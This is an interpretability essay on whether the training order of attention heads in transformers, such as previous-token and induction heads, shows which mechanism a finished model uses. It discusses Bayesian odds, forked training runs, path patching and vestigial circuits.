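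The mechanisms do make different predictions about the checkpoints:

| | Standard | Position-based |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It passes on | that token's identity | that copy's position |
| The induction head uses this in its | keys | queries |
| What should rise by the time induction works | previous-token score, K-composition | attention to earlier copies, Q-composition |

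Researchers could measure attention to earlier copies on the same repeated random sequences as prefix matching, by averaging $a_{i,i-L}$ instead of $a_{i,i-L+1}$.

No checkpoint should have a working induction head without the earlier head it depends on. However, the earlier head doesn't have to be complete before the induction head starts to develop. The two can develop together, and in most of the Markov-chain experiments the second layer begins learning first.

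### From order to odds

Let $K$ stand for the standard mechanism and $Q$ for the position-based one, after the type of composition each uses. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after an observation $E$ from the training record:

$$\frac{P(K\mid E)}{P(Q\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid K)}{P(E\mid Q)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(Q)}$$

Suppose a finished model contains both kinds of earlier head and the two mechanisms seem equally likely, so the odds start at 1. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

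In the checkpoints, a previous-token head appears before prefix matching rises. If the model uses $K$, the probability of seeing this might be 95%, allowing for a head too weak to detect. But previous-token heads also help predict trigrams, so one would probably form early even if the model uses $Q$, say with a probability of 80%. Seeing the predicted order is therefore very weak evidence for $K$. It moves us from even odds to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability of $K$ from 50% to only 54%.

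Suppose the checkpoints also show no duplicate-token head until long after induction works. Given the first observation, this might have a probability of 50% under $K$ and 5% under $Q$. The odds then increase tenfold to about 11.9, which makes the probability of $K$ 92%. Most of the evidence for $K$ therefore comes from the late appearance of the duplicate-token head, which $Q$ needs.

This calculation assumes that there are only two candidates, which the XOR results make hard to take for granted. Adding a third possibility, an unknown mechanism that needs neither kind of head, changes the result:

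| Mechanism | Before | Probability of both observations | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 40% | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 66% |
| $Q$ | 40% | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 6% |
| Unknown | 20% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 28% |

The observations nearly rule out $Q$, but they also make the unknown mechanism more likely. Learning order can eliminate a candidate that lacked a necessary part, but it provides little evidence about candidates that didn't need that part. It also can't distinguish between explanations that use the same parts, as many of the XOR circuits probably do.

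### When the order depends on the training setup

A stage that comes first in one training run may be unnecessary in another. An induction head can work without a previous-token head if the model uses smeared keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's key. Transformers trained on Markov chains skip the long unigram plateau when token frequencies don't help predict the next token.

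In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences that compare two countries by area. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to determine what best predicted the model's answers. When comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, the models first chose the country that the training text mentioned more often. They then favoured the country in a particular position in the question, such as the one named first, and only later learned to choose the larger country.

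With 1% comparisons, the models skipped the position phase and went straight from frequency to the correct answer. With 0.01%, they never got beyond the position phase. The frequency phase was almost the same in every mixture, but when the researchers made all countries about equally common in the training data, it nearly vanished and the correct method emerged earliest.

The other runs show that the model doesn't need to build its comparison on the position rule, though someone who had seen only the 0.1% run might have concluded that the comparison was built this way. A single training record isn't enough to tell whether a mechanism uses what the model learned earlier or merely develops after it.

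Researchers can test whether a mechanism depends on a supposed part by changing when that part forms and checking whether the mechanism's timing changes too. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable design, the forked run, in which training continues from one checkpoint in two or more versions that differ in a single factor. For induction heads, researchers could fork the run shortly before prefix matching rises, then penalise attention to the previous token in one version and attention to earlier copies in another. A third version, with a penalty on attention to unrelated positions, would show how much any such penalty slows learning. If the model is forming the standard circuit, penalising attention to the previous token should delay induction most.

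The model might switch to the other mechanism, much as BERT learned an alternative strategy when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention. So even if every version had learned induction by the end of training, the blocked part could still have mattered. The researchers would also have to compare when each version learned induction and what its composition scores were.

### Structures that outlive their use

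Naomi Saphra argues in the essay *Interpretability Creationism* that some structures in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and that others may be side effects of training that never had a use. A 2025 Quanta Magazine interview with Saphra also raises the possibility that seemingly important structures in language models are no longer used. Language models behave like n-gram predictors early in training and differently later, so structures from the early stage are plausible candidates for vestigial ones.

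This weakens the argument from learning order. A GPT-2 model could build the standard circuit first and later switch to the position-based one, keeping its previous-token head for other predictions. The evidence from training would still point to the standard circuit, even though the finished model no longer used it.

An early strategy can remain active, though. In Chan and colleagues' models, the frequency bias weakened after its phase ended but never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the correct country was also the one mentioned more often.

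Ablating the previous-token head in the finished model would be an imprecise test, since it could also damage trigram prediction. A better test interferes only with the connection between the two heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, developed a method for this. They run the model on one text but supply a different text to every path through the network that a hypothesis calls unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, the loss stays the same. They score it as

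$$1-\frac{\text{average change in loss under the hypothesis}}{\text{average change if the induction heads don't matter}}$$

The denominator is the change when all paths through the induction heads receive the wrong text. The changes are absolute values, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others.

Researchers tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The claim that the induction heads' keys depend on earlier tokens only through the previous-token head scored 53%. The claim that the queries come directly from the current token scored 49%, and the claim that the values come directly from the attended token scored 64%. Together, the three claims scored 28%. The score rose to 49% when the researchers also allowed information that other first-layer heads copy from the relevant positions, while limiting the keys to information from the previous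 token and the token itself.

The position-based mechanism can't explain the remainder, because position vectors never enter this model's residual stream. Part of the remainder seems to come from tokens further back, which also influence the keys.

The same method could compare the two mechanisms in GPT-2. Researchers would patch the path from the previous-token heads to an induction head's keys, then the path from the duplicate-token heads to its queries, and see which matters more. This test needs only the finished network, but repeating it on earlier checkpoints, where they exist, would show whether the model once used a connection that it no longer uses.

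### Following the connection instead of the head

The heads that researchers watched forming may also not be the ones that perform the task in the finished network, as the turnover among induction heads in Pythia and OLMoE shows. In one of the GPT-2 models that He, Wu and colleagues examined, the number of heads needed for the sentence-completion task went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training. This may not have been a real reorganisation, because a set of heads counted as sufficient only if it carried the answer in more than 95% of cases. A pair that slipped from 95.1% to 94.9% would no longer qualify.

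Turnover among induction heads matters less if researchers track the connections between heads rather than individual heads. At each checkpoint, they could identify the current induction heads and test which heads in earlier layers supply their keys and queries. If new induction heads also rely on previous-token heads, the case for the standard mechanism is stronger because that mechanism has formed more than once. If they rely on duplicate-token heads instead, the evidence from early checkpoints no longer describes the current mechanism.

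Barez and colleagues describe a coarser check that doesn't require knowing the heads. It measures the loss along the straight line between the weights of two models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

A rise in the loss between the two ends suggests that the models use different mechanisms, though this interpretation rests partly on a conjecture. If the loss doesn't rise, the mechanisms may still differ. The check could therefore help researchers decide where to look for a change, but it wouldn't identify the change itself.

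### Training history and tests on the finished model

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to explain why a model developed a behaviour as well as how the model produces it. They point out that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint. An explanation of the training process could apply to every model that the process produces.

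Olsson and colleagues studied training for a more practical reason. The mathematical methods that work for two-layer attention-only models are hard to apply to large models with MLP layers, so the team watched how structures formed during training and disturbed the process. They call the resulting case relatively strong, though not conclusive.

Some questions can't be answered from finished models alone. Saphra and colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly and found that they fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters might have been lasting alternatives, or one might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. The final models were consistent with both explanations. Earlier checkpoints supported the first, because models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued.

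Yet according to the same essay, causal claims require interventions, while simple claims, such as what a neuron responds to, need no training history. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede a change in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers identify a finished mechanism, then look for its beginnings in the saved checkpoints. With many heads and several scores to choose from, they are likely to find a head with a score that rose before the behaviour changed, so the probabilities in Bayes' rule should be less favourable than they seem. Researchers could avoid this problem by naming the expected part in advance and testing the prediction on new training runs.

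Barez and colleagues note that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows that the ability depends on that head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation produced the ability. Showing that it did requires intervening during training, for example with smeared keys.

Learning order is only a prior on the mechanism a finished network uses. It can suggest which connections to test first, but a well-designed test of those connections should override it, because the mechanism may have changed since it formed. The order deserves more weight when the question is how the ability arose, or whether another training run would produce it in the same way, because tests on one finished network are not enough to answer those questions.
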